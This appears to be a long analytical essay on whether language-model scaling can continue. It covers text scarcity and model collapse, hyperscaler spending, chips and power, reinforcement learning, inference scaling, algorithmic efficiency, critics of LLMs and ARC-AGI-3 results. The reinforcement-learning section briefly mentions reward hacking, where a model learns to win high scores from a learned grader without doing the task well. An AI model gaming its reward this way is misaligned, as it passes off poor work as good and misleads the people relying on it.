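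Models can also write new text themselves. The usual objection is "model collapse", which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before it. Rare material disappeared first, and later the text degenerated. For example, if a phrase turns up once in a million sentences and a model writes a million sentences for its successor, there is a 37% chance that the phrase is missing from all of them. The successor then cannot learn it, and neither can any model after that.

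But a company's models would collapse this way only if it threw away its human text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) kept the original data and added each generation's output to it, and the error stopped climbing. So the collapse experiments are weak evidence that synthetic data must ruin models. It is harder to say whether synthetic data can help as much as new human text, since a model that only rephrases its training data learns nothing new about the world. According to Stanford's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*, synthetic data is not yet replacing real data in pretraining.

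Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, is more optimistic. It expects synthetic data, together with images, video and sound, to be enough for the training runs of 2030, though finding the data may be challenging. Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past the shortage fairly smoothly by training on interaction data, which records what happens when an agent runs a program it has written or tries something in a simulation or the real world. These records add information because the outcomes depend on something other than the model. But every attempt takes computation, whereas collecting text from the web took very little. If interaction data works, developers will have to spend more on chips to make up for the shortage of text, so the limits on money and hardware will matter more.

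### Money

Training compute has grown roughly fourfold a year, mainly for two reasons. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware has increased the computation a dollar buys about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, and that investment in hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for the last decade. Investment growth has to slow first, since no company can spend more than it can earn or borrow.

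Entrepreneur Middle East's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) puts the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at more than $720 billion for 2026, nearly five times their 2023 total. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) puts the rise at 77%, from $410 billion in 2025. Not all of this money goes to AI, and other companies build data centres too, but the total is a fair guide to how much further spending can grow. The table projects this total forward at 77% a year and at the 2.5-fold rate, and compares the results with a US economy of $30 trillion, slightly less than its present size.

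| Year | Spending at 77% growth | Share of US GDP | Spending at 2.5-fold growth | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.73 trillion | 2.4% | $0.73 trillion | 2.4% |
| 2027 | $1.28 trillion | 4.3% | $1.81 trillion | 6.0% |
| 2028 | $2.27 trillion | 7.6% | $4.53 trillion | 15% |
| 2029 | $4.02 trillion | 13% | $11.3 trillion | 38% |

The four companies had combined revenue of about $1.6 trillion in 2025. Their capital spending would pass that figure in 2027 if it grew 2.5-fold a year, and in 2028 if it grew 77% a year. Rising revenue and borrowing might sustain the growth for another year or so. At either rate, spending would reach a tenth of GDP by 2029, and it is hard to imagine it going higher unless AI is already making the economy much larger.

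Spending on the largest single project can grow for longer than total spending can, because it starts as a small share of the total. The biggest AI data centre on Epoch's list, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle in Indiana, has a capital cost of about $35 billion, a twentieth of what the four companies plan to spend in 2026. If the cost of the biggest site grew 2.5-fold every year, it would equal their whole 2026 budget in a little over three years, around the end of 2029. A company could therefore keep up the trend in training compute for most of the decade by concentrating its money on its largest project, which would leave less for serving customers and running experiments.

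Investors may lose patience well before that. The AI100 panel found no sign of AI's economic impact in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns, and wrote that AI "is not yet paying its way". But Entrepreneur Middle East reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $1 billion in 2024 to $65 billion in August 2026. Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that if AI companies' revenue kept tripling every year, it would exceed hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030, about what the largest models of 2030 would require. A fast-growing industry can lose money for years and still be a good investment, so we can't tell from poor returns today when the spending will stop, though they do make it more vulnerable if investors become more pessimistic.

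If spending levelled off, computation would still grow, because each year's budget would buy better chips. But at 1.5-fold growth a year, a tenfold increase would take almost six years, compared with 20 months at fourfold growth.

### Chips and power

More money can expand computing capacity only if manufacturers can make the hardware. The world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI, and one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* gives 2.6-fold growth in the latest year, as of November 2026. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, so they are only weak evidence that growth has slowed.

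Advanced AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor to feed it data quickly enough. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it. Higher prices encourage them and TSMC to expand, but a new plant takes years to build and equip, so after a surge, demand can exceed supply for a long time even when buyers have plenty of money.

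Electricity has the same problem. Mint's *The AI World Order, and India's place in it* cites a capacity of 29.6 gigawatts for AI data centres, about as much as New York uses at its peak. Data centres of all kinds used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, and the International Energy Agency expects about 950 by 2030. That is growth of only 14% a year, far slower than the growth in computation. More efficient chips and a larger AI share of data centres can make up part of the difference, but not indefinitely. Power plants and transmission lines also need the consent of people who live nearby. Ana Maria Constantin reports that US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026.

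Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, from August 2024, combines these limits into one estimate. Epoch assumed that a training run could last two to nine months, and that one company could obtain only 10% to 40% of the available chips and of the power available for training spread over several sites. A single campus of 1 to 5 gigawatts would allow a run of $10^{28}$ to $3\times10^{29}$ operations. Overall, Epoch judged that a run of about $2\times10^{29}$ operations would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would be the tightest limit, followed by chip production.

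Such a run would be 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's training run and 400 times the size of Grok 4's. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would reach that size early in 2029, and fourfold growth would reach it late that year. By Epoch's estimate, the trend can continue for about three more years but not for ten. The estimate is more than two years old, and a faster or slower build-out since then would change it. The dates would not move much, because at fourfold growth, doubling the largest feasible run adds only six months.

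Companies have already begun building much of what this trend needs next. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could carry out 23 runs the size of GPT-4's each month, and expected a sister site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027. At full capacity, the Wisconsin site would perform about $1.4\times10^{28}$ operations in three months, 27 times the total used to train Grok 4. A run of that size at the end of 2027 or early in 2028 would be close to the fourfold trend. It would also need more than 200 trillion tokens at the Chinchilla ratio, two thirds of the estimated stock of public text, so text and hardware may become scarce within a year or two of each other.

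Developers can also enlarge a training run by letting it go on longer. In *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, Epoch AI finds that runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year and, if the trend continues, could last a full year by around 2029 (90% confidence interval: 2026 to 2036). Epoch considers runs longer than a year unlikely, presumably because better chips and methods would appear before they finished. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, annual growth in training compute would fall from fourfold to about 2.9-fold.

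Companies could respond by adding chips faster, as they have mostly done so far. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* notes that training the original transformer in 2017 took 8 chips and 12 hours, while training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took around 16,000 chips and two months. But chips that share a training run have to keep exchanging results, so adding chips increases the amount of data that has to move every second. Past a certain number, extra chips are idle much of the time. Epoch's analysis concerns runs beyond $10^{28}$ operations, which the trend reaches around mid-2027.

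### What a slowdown would do to progress

These limits on text, money and power all fall between about 2027 and 2030, which is when many people who expect AGI soon expect it. How much a slowdown would delay progress is the subject of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They link the growth of METR's time horizon to computation with a short model:

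$$\frac{d\ln Y}{dt} = \gamma\left(\frac{d\ln C}{dt} + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,\frac{d\ln E}{dt}\right)$$

Here $Y$ is the time horizon, $C$ is the compute used for training and $E$ is the compute used for experiments. The horizon grows by $\gamma$ percent when effective compute grows by 1%, and algorithms improve by $\lambda/\beta$ percent when experimental compute grows by 1%. A larger $\beta$ means that good ideas get harder to find more quickly. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that rate. Halving the growth of compute then halves the growth of the horizon, because researchers with fewer chips also discover fewer algorithmic improvements.

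The paper tests one part of this, that $\gamma$ stays constant, on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models within each family differ in size but share the same algorithms. Plotted on logarithmic axes, horizon rose with training compute in roughly straight lines. A single slope for all 30 data points explained 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences between families and tests, and 95% after a correction for models with too little training text for their size. The lines levelled off slightly at the top, which would make future progress slower than the paper's model predicts. The paper also infers most of the horizons from other benchmarks instead of measuring them, and it does not call the evidence decisive.

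They then used OpenAI's own projection of its spending on computation, in which growth stays close to the past trend until about 2028 and then slows. Under that projection, models reach a one-month horizon, meaning they complete tasks of that length half the time, in 2033 instead of 2029. Requiring them to succeed 80% of the time lengthens the delay from four years to seven, because they reach that standard later and more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period.

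This also means that a slowdown doesn't affect anything achieved before it starts. Horizons have grown faster than the paper's trend, which doubles every seven months. In May 2026, METR gave 16 hours as a lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview. Getting from there to a working month of 167 hours takes about 3.4 doublings, which is two years at the paper's rate, or four if growth halves immediately. If horizons double about every four months, as the UK AI Security Institute found, it takes 14 months, and models would reach 167 hours in 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown.

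The acceleration is also a problem for the model. Training compute has grown at a fairly steady rate since 2020, so under the model horizons should have too, yet METR found that their doubling time since 2024 was less than half the average since 2019. Something besides compute must have contributed, probably the new emphasis on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. If those gains continue, a compute slowdown will delay progress less than Whitfill and colleagues calculate, but if they were a one-off, the old proportion between compute growth and horizon growth may return. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that AI systems won't take over AI research and improve algorithms quickly on a fixed stock of chips. If that happened, progress would be much faster than they forecast.

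Existing AI systems would keep their abilities and continue to get cheaper to run even if inputs ran short. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and more efficient algorithms would cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year, even if investment stopped growing. At that rate, computation that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. If scaling ran out of inputs in 2029, many more people could afford to run that year's best models a few years later and use any dangerous abilities those models had.

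## Gains from reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better algorithms

Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, and better algorithms and data probably explain why the time horizons METR measures have grown faster than training compute since 2024. None of these requires a larger pretraining run, so many people expect progress to continue after pretraining stalls. But computing power grew quickly while these methods were succeeding, and some of their gains may depend on that growth.

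### Reinforcement learning on tasks with a check

Reinforcement learning has worked best on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known results. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe how training usually turns the scores into changes to the model. It compares the score $r_i$ of each answer with the average for all the model's answers to the same problem, of which there were 16 in their experiments:

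$$d_i = r_i - \frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} r_j$$

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and four of the 16 are right. The average is 0.25, so $d_i$ is 0.75 for the right answers and −0.25 for the wrong ones. Training then raises or lowers the probability of each answer in proportion to $d_i$, without anyone showing the model how to solve the problem. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that rewarding results in this way was enough to make a model write out long chains of reasoning. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for one version of that model used only 3.75% as much computation as pretraining.

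If all 16 answers are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries has a 15% chance of at least one success in 16, which falls to 1.6% if it solves the problem once in a thousand. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls problems on which every attempt fails a critical challenge and notes that one popular method discards them. Reinforcement learning therefore works best on problems that the model can already solve occasionally, and pretraining largely determines which problems those are.

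Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new or only makes existing abilities more reliable. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found evidence for both. They trained two open models, Qwen and Gemma, on 48,000 mathematics problems, then gave the models up to 1,024 tries at each test problem. Most often, especially in mathematics, a trained model did better on a single try but solved fewer problems within 1,024 tries than it had before training, because it used certain approaches more often and others less. But on BoxNet, a reasoning task that Qwen rarely solved before this training, its success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% on a single try and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 tries.

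About one in eight of the trained Qwen model's answers used an approach that did not appear in any of the untrained model's 16 answers to the same question. This doesn't prove that the approach was new, since an approach the untrained model used 5% of the time would be missing from 44% of sets of 16 answers. If reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities more reliable, its gains will end once a model reliably does everything that pretraining made possible. Those gains could still be large, because an ability that shows up once in a thousand tries is useless to anyone who can't tell which try succeeded.

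The gains do level off for any particular model and set of problems. After experiments that took more than 400,000 hours of chip time, Khatri and colleagues fitted them with an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

Here $R$ is the share of test problems the model solves, $R_0$ is the share it solved at the start, $R_{\max}$ is the ceiling on that share, and $C$ is the computation spent on reinforcement learning. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount of computation at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. With $B = 1$, a run reaches 90% of the possible gain at nine times $C_{\text{mid}}$ and needs 11 times as much computation to reach 99%.

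Developers can raise the ceiling, though. Khatri and colleagues raised it from 52% to 61% by using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, which reduced a mismatch between the software that generated answers and the software that trained the model on them. A larger model also had a higher ceiling. It overtook a smaller one while using a sixth as much computation for reinforcement learning, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). If pretraining stalled, developers could still look for better training methods but would no longer get higher ceilings from larger models.

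Reinforcement learning is weakest on tasks where no program can grade the work, such as writing a business strategy. Developers can train a second model as the grader, but the first model may then learn to get high scores without doing the task well, which researchers call reward hacking. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the history of several research projects, quotes DeepSeek's team saying it avoided such graders for this reason. The team also gave up on scoring individual steps of reasoning, because it's hard to define a step or judge whether one is correct.

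Companies are responding by turning more kinds of work into tasks whose results can be checked. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of firms that build practice environments for skills such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. He finds it odd that some people are optimistic about this approach and also expect AGI soon, because a system that learned the way people do would make it pointless. His objection would be weaker if training on a few skills improved many others. The results of Cheng and colleagues are not encouraging, since the same mathematics training moved their two models' performance in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics. But those models were small and their training was short, so larger ones might generalise better.

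### Longer reasoning

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that reinforcement learning has helped mostly by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning. He compared two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, which plot scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, against computation. A hundredfold increase in computation at answer time raised the score from about 20% to about 80%. Ord found this typical across several models and tests, although some level off earlier. A hundredfold increase in computation for reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to about 66%. Because the line for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, Ord estimated that it needs twice as many tenfold increases, or 10,000 times the computation, to go from 20% to 80%.

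This figure is rough because OpenAI left the numbers off the computation axis, so Ord had to read the slopes from the picture. A gain of 33 points per hundredfold increase would imply a factor of about 4,300. A later OpenAI graph, on which Ord reads a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, would imply about 7,400. Even the lowest of these is more than 40 times the factor required for inference scaling.

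At first, reinforcement learning could still improve models with little extra computation, because developers had been using so little for it. If it uses 1% as much computation as pretraining, increasing it tenfold adds about 9% to the total used for training. Once the two are equal, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, from early 2026, Ord estimated that developers could increase reinforcement learning about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and tenfold again after that. He expected a slight slowdown that year but thought METR's time horizons might keep rising as developers spent more on reasoning.

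Ord expects developers to rely mainly on inference scaling once this growth ends. A company pays for training once, but it pays for reasoning every time somebody uses the model. If good answers take 30 times as much computation, every answer costs 30 times as much. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord points out that METR's graphs show the length of the tasks an AI agent can do but not what the work costs.

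Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer outputs useful, but expects the extra cost to be temporary. It estimates that the price of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year, so a hundredfold increase in reasoning would cost no more than the original amount after two to three years. For example, in April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of the FrontierMath problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million, at about a third of the cost. Epoch warns that the price trend may overstate the abilities of small models trained to imitate larger ones, which tend to do better on benchmarks than in use.

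Epoch AI also doubts that reinforcement learning still scales as badly as Ord's graphs suggest. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best method gained more than twice as much from each tenfold increase in computation as an older standard method did. If developers have doubled the slope since o1, Ord's factor of 10,000 falls to 100. But the experiments used far less computation than o1, so they show only that the slope can change a lot. Epoch also cites Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who points out that the model's cost should be compared with the cost of paying a person to do the same job. A model that uses ten times as many tokens for a job that would take a person ten times as long is no less economical.

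Even free computation would not make inference scaling work on every problem. The untrained Qwen model solved 34% of BoxNet problems within 1,024 tries. With a 3.8% chance on every problem, it would have solved practically all of them, so its chance on most of the unsolved ones must have been close to zero, and more tries would have helped little. Reinforcement learning enabled the model to solve another 17% of the problems. Inference scaling would still be possible if pretraining stalled, since it requires no training run, but without better models it would eventually be limited by problems like these.

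### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic efficiency describes how much computation it takes to train a model to a given level of performance. If a new method needs a third as much computation as the old one, efficiency has tripled. Developers can then train an equally good model with less computation, or a better model with the same amount.

Genewein and colleagues arrived at tenfold yearly growth in effective compute by multiplying 1.5-fold growth from better hardware, 2.5-fold from higher spending and threefold from better algorithms, and rounding down:

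$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 = 11.25$$

If spending stopped growing, progress would slow noticeably but would not stop. The product would fall to $1.5 \times 3 = 4.5$, so a tenfold increase in effective compute would take 18 months instead of 11. By the scaling laws for pretraining, halving the reducible error would take two and a half to three years instead of a little under two.

The threefold gain from algorithms is the least certain of these numbers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects the published estimates, including two by Ho and colleagues, one by Scher and one by Whitfill and colleagues.

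| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | Mainly a statistical model |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3-fold | 2 to 40 | Statistical model |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 2 to 50 | Mainly a statistical model |
| Scher, 2025 | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | Falling computation for a fixed score |

The estimates differ partly because the 2024 figure covers only pretraining, while the others include some gains from later stages. The methods also have different weaknesses. Ho's statistical model assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this, the true growth rate could be as low as one-ninth of the estimate.

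Scher's method picks a score and measures how quickly the computation needed to reach it falls. This relies on few models and can give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with about a fifth of the training compute, which works out at a 244-million-fold improvement a year. The method also measures how little computation followers need to catch up, and followers can use distillation, which means training a small model on a large model's output. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the computation. Distillation reduces the computation needed for existing abilities, but a leading developer can't use it to surpass the best existing model. It doesn't explain all of the high estimates, since some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found rapid gains.

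Epoch AI guesses that efficiency grows tenfold a year, with a range of twofold to 50-fold, when later stages of training are included. If spending stopped growing, a tenfold gain would still increase effective compute 15-fold a year, which is faster than Genewein and colleagues' estimate for a scenario in which spending keeps growing. A twofold gain would increase it only threefold a year.

### Whether the gains depend on scale

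These calculations assume that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate even if computing grew more slowly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt this. The researchers tried to find the sources of the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They removed modern components from a small transformer, measured how much more computation it then needed, and found that the components accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Adding other improvements reported in the literature brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

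They found much of the missing gain by comparing transformers with LSTMs, the networks that transformers replaced, at different scales. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023 gives the transformer a 352-fold advantage. At that scale, Chinchilla's better balance between model size and training text multiplies the gain by 3.7, and all the other improvements multiply it by another 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of it. Genewein and colleagues, by contrast, attribute efficiency gains largely to many small changes.

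If the reducible error of an old method falls as $C^{-\kappa_{\text{old}}}$ and that of a new one as $C^{-\kappa_{\text{new}}}$, the efficiency gain from switching is:

$$f(C) \propto C^{\,1-\kappa_{\text{old}}/\kappa_{\text{new}}}$$

If the old and new methods have equal exponents, the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain rises with computation, even without new inventions. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that modern transformers seem to become 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, while the computation used to train them grows 4.1-fold a year. This implies $f$ grows roughly as $C^{0.35}$. If computation grew only 1.5-fold a year, the yearly gain would fall to about 15%, and if computation stopped growing, the yearly gain would be zero.

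So the figure of 4.5 for a world in which spending stops growing may be too high. Suppose that 88% of the threefold yearly gain, measured in logarithms, depends on growth in computation and shrinks in proportion to it. Effective compute would then grow about 2.3-fold a year, and halving the reducible error would take about five years. This assumption is pessimistic because some of that 88% came from the invention of the transformer, which already gave a gain of about 77-fold at 2017 scale.

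The evidence for scale dependence is also limited. The transformers in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the paper extrapolates its results across five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap, and they ran no experiments on training data. Epoch adds that models improved over the last year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

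Better data may account for most of the gains. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for gains that growth in computation doesn't explain. Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by training small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they made it about 15 times as efficient, or 1.57 times per year, far less than the 44 times that multiplying the two gains would give.

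Patel and Han caution that work on model design still mattered, because much of it made very large training runs possible. They also suspect that careful selection of text matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poorer material. Most of the datasets they tested were selected from the same web archive, and selection can improve a fixed stock of text only so far. If better data caused most of the efficiency gains, those gains could therefore fade when text runs short, even if chips remained plentiful.

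A slowdown in computing would also make it harder to discover improvements. Gundlach and colleagues note that an improvement that matters only at large scale may look minor, or even harmful, in a small experiment. Khatri and colleagues found that some reinforcement learning methods that look better with little computation turn out worse with a lot. Existing inventions whose benefits depend on scale would also stop bringing new gains if computing stopped growing. But developers would keep the chips they already had, and a new design whose error fell faster with scale could still bring a large gain at today's computing budgets, as the transformer did at 2017 budgets.

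### What "LLM scaling has ended" could mean

Pretraining might stall because text runs out while investors are still paying for new chips. Developers could then put more computation into reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and experiments, and models would probably keep improving at mathematics and software for some time. The limits of reinforcement learning would matter more each year, because the pretrained models it builds on would no longer be getting much better.

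Reinforcement learning might instead stall while pretraining continues, either because it becomes as expensive as Ord predicts or because developers run out of tasks whose answers they can check. Larger pretrained models could later get reinforcement learning moving again by occasionally solving problems that earlier models never solved. Inference scaling could stall for a particular job when the model's reasoning costs more than paying a person to do it, but that limit would rise as prices fell.

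A halt in spending growth would affect everything at once, but hardware and algorithms would still improve. Effective compute might grow from about twofold to 15-fold a year, depending mostly on which account of algorithmic progress is right. At the low end, LLMs would improve so slowly that many people would call it a plateau, while at the high end people might barely notice a slowdown.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, gave a well-known version of the claim in an interview that *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) summarises. He called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said another age of research would begin in 2026. He made this forecast as the founder of Safe Superintelligence, which has raised $3 billion, so he evidently does not think the end of the age of scaling means advanced AI is far off.

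## What language models may lack, and the alternatives being built

LLMs could fall short of AGI even if text, chips and money all stay plentiful, if AGI needs an ability that this kind of training never produces. Several prominent researchers expect this. They disagree about which ability is missing, and most are working on ways to supply it.

### Learning on the job, and from little experience

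An LLM's parameters stop changing when its training ends. The model can use whatever is in its context, the text it is currently working with, but it keeps nothing once the task is over. An employee can learn from a mistake and avoid repeating it, whereas someone has to warn the LLM again every time. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning. The obvious remedy is to keep training the model on its daily work, but this tends to cause "catastrophic forgetting", in which the parameter changes that teach a new skill damage old ones.

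People also learn from much less experience than AI systems do. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the publication Transformer, uses driving as an example. The writer needed 50 supervised hours at the wheel to qualify for a licence in Florida. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles of road, and billions more in simulation. Even at a constant 60 miles an hour, 50 hours is only 3,000 miles, so Waymo's system has driven over 60,000 times as far on real roads. Ilya Sutskever makes a similar complaint, that today's models generalise far worse than people do. His company has not said how it hopes to close the gap.

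The comparison between learner drivers and Waymo's system overstates how quickly people learn by a little, since a learner driver has already spent sixteen years watching things move, with a brain that evolved for the task. Waymo's system is also a different kind of neural network from an LLM. If it learns slowly too, the problem may lie in deep learning generally, and replacing LLMs with another kind of deep network wouldn't necessarily fix it.

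François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI tests, treats efficient learning as the essence of intelligence. His ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. Under this definition, a system that could do all human cognitive work, but only after a million practice examples of each kind, would not be AGI. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that reasoning models can automate a field only if pretraining covered its knowledge and its answers can be checked exactly. People don't have this limitation. If the paper is right, companies can extend LLMs to one field after another by paying for data and checkers, and still never get a system that can handle a field it wasn't prepared for.

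### Cause and effect, and going beyond human writing

Yann LeCun said before he left Meta that "we are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs". He objects that predicting text teaches a model how people describe the world, while an agent has to know what would follow from an action that nobody has taken yet. An agent with a good model of cause and effect could compare several plans before trying any. According to Transformer, people who share LeCun's view suspect that LLMs often fail on long, multi-step tasks because they lack such a model. Byrnes's hint about flexible hierarchical planning concerns the same weakness.

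In a 2025 lecture at the Royal Society, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said that predicting sequences is "just one of the things the mind does", according to R&D World. He has argued since 1998 that neural networks go wrong when a problem differs too much from their training data. He would build hybrid systems from specialised parts, and his favourite AI system is AlphaFold 3, which only predicts the structure of biological molecules. He also doubts that AGI is the right goal for now.

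Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects that LLMs learn from what people have written and not from the consequences of their own actions. A system that only imitates people has no way to discover where they were wrong. Sutton wrote to Marcus to praise him for pointing out the limitations of LLMs, and Marcus now quotes the message in his talks. But they agree about little else. Sutton's famous essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues that general methods with lots of computation usually beat attempts to build in human ideas about thinking, while Marcus wants more built-in structure.

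Recent mathematics is a fair test of whether LLMs can go beyond human writing. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem. Genewein and colleagues list other results from 2026, including a proof that solutions to one version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. They also mention hundreds of manuscripts written by AI systems, many in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

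If these results are correct, the models can't have copied them from their training text, so LLM-based systems can go beyond what people have written, at least in mathematics. This doesn't refute Sutton, because reinforcement learning on checkable problems, which he recommends, probably accounts for much of the skill. It doesn't refute Chollet either, since mathematics is well covered in text and its answers are easy to check. A new proof within an existing theory is also different from a new theory, and *ARC-AGI-3* claims that machines able to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" are still well out of reach.

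### Tests built to expose the gaps

Chollet introduced the first ARC-AGI test in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, one before and one after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules involve only basic ideas such as objects and symmetry, so wide reading helps little. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20%, and that most AI methods made little progress for five years.

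Two methods then raised scores sharply. In 2024, contestants reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a model adjusts its parameters on a puzzle's own examples before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and o3 showed that long reasoning could also work. Models that answer without reasoning still did poorly in March 2026, despite seven years of larger pretraining runs. This supports Chollet's claim that pretraining alone leaves something out, but developers supplied the missing part by using the same kind of network differently.

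ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format but needs several steps of reasoning, and people take about five minutes per puzzle. At its launch, LLMs that didn't reason at length scored 0%, and reasoning models only a few percent. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6%. ARC Prize suspects that some of this progress came from training on similar puzzles. A company can have a model invent such puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked, millions of times over. The foundation's evidence is that Gemini 3's reasoning used the test's own numbering of colours, in which green is 3 and magenta is 6, though the prompt mentioned neither the numbering nor the name of the test.

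ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or what counts as winning. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists the abilities the designers had in mind as exploration, planning, memory, goal acquisition and alignment, and several of these are what LeCun and Byrnes think LLMs lack. The score for a level depends on how many actions the player takes:

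$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Here $a$ is the number of actions the AI used and $h$ is the number used by a typical person who finished the level. An AI that needs ten times as many actions as the person scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and the run stops once the AI has used $5h$ actions on a level.

These rules make weak players' scores extremely low. In a game with five levels, the first level is worth a fifteenth of the total, so an AI that finishes only that level, using five times as many actions as a human, scores $0.2^2 \times \tfrac{1}{15}$, or 0.27%. At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. The models had clearly failed, but their scores exaggerate how far they were behind people. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who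 tried each game finished it, so a typical person might not finish them all.

### From under 1% to 99.9% in six months

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to a task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both sets of results for games that the foundation keeps private:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
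|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. Between turns, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own model. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compact the record when it gets too long. OpenAI had found in July that these two features tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

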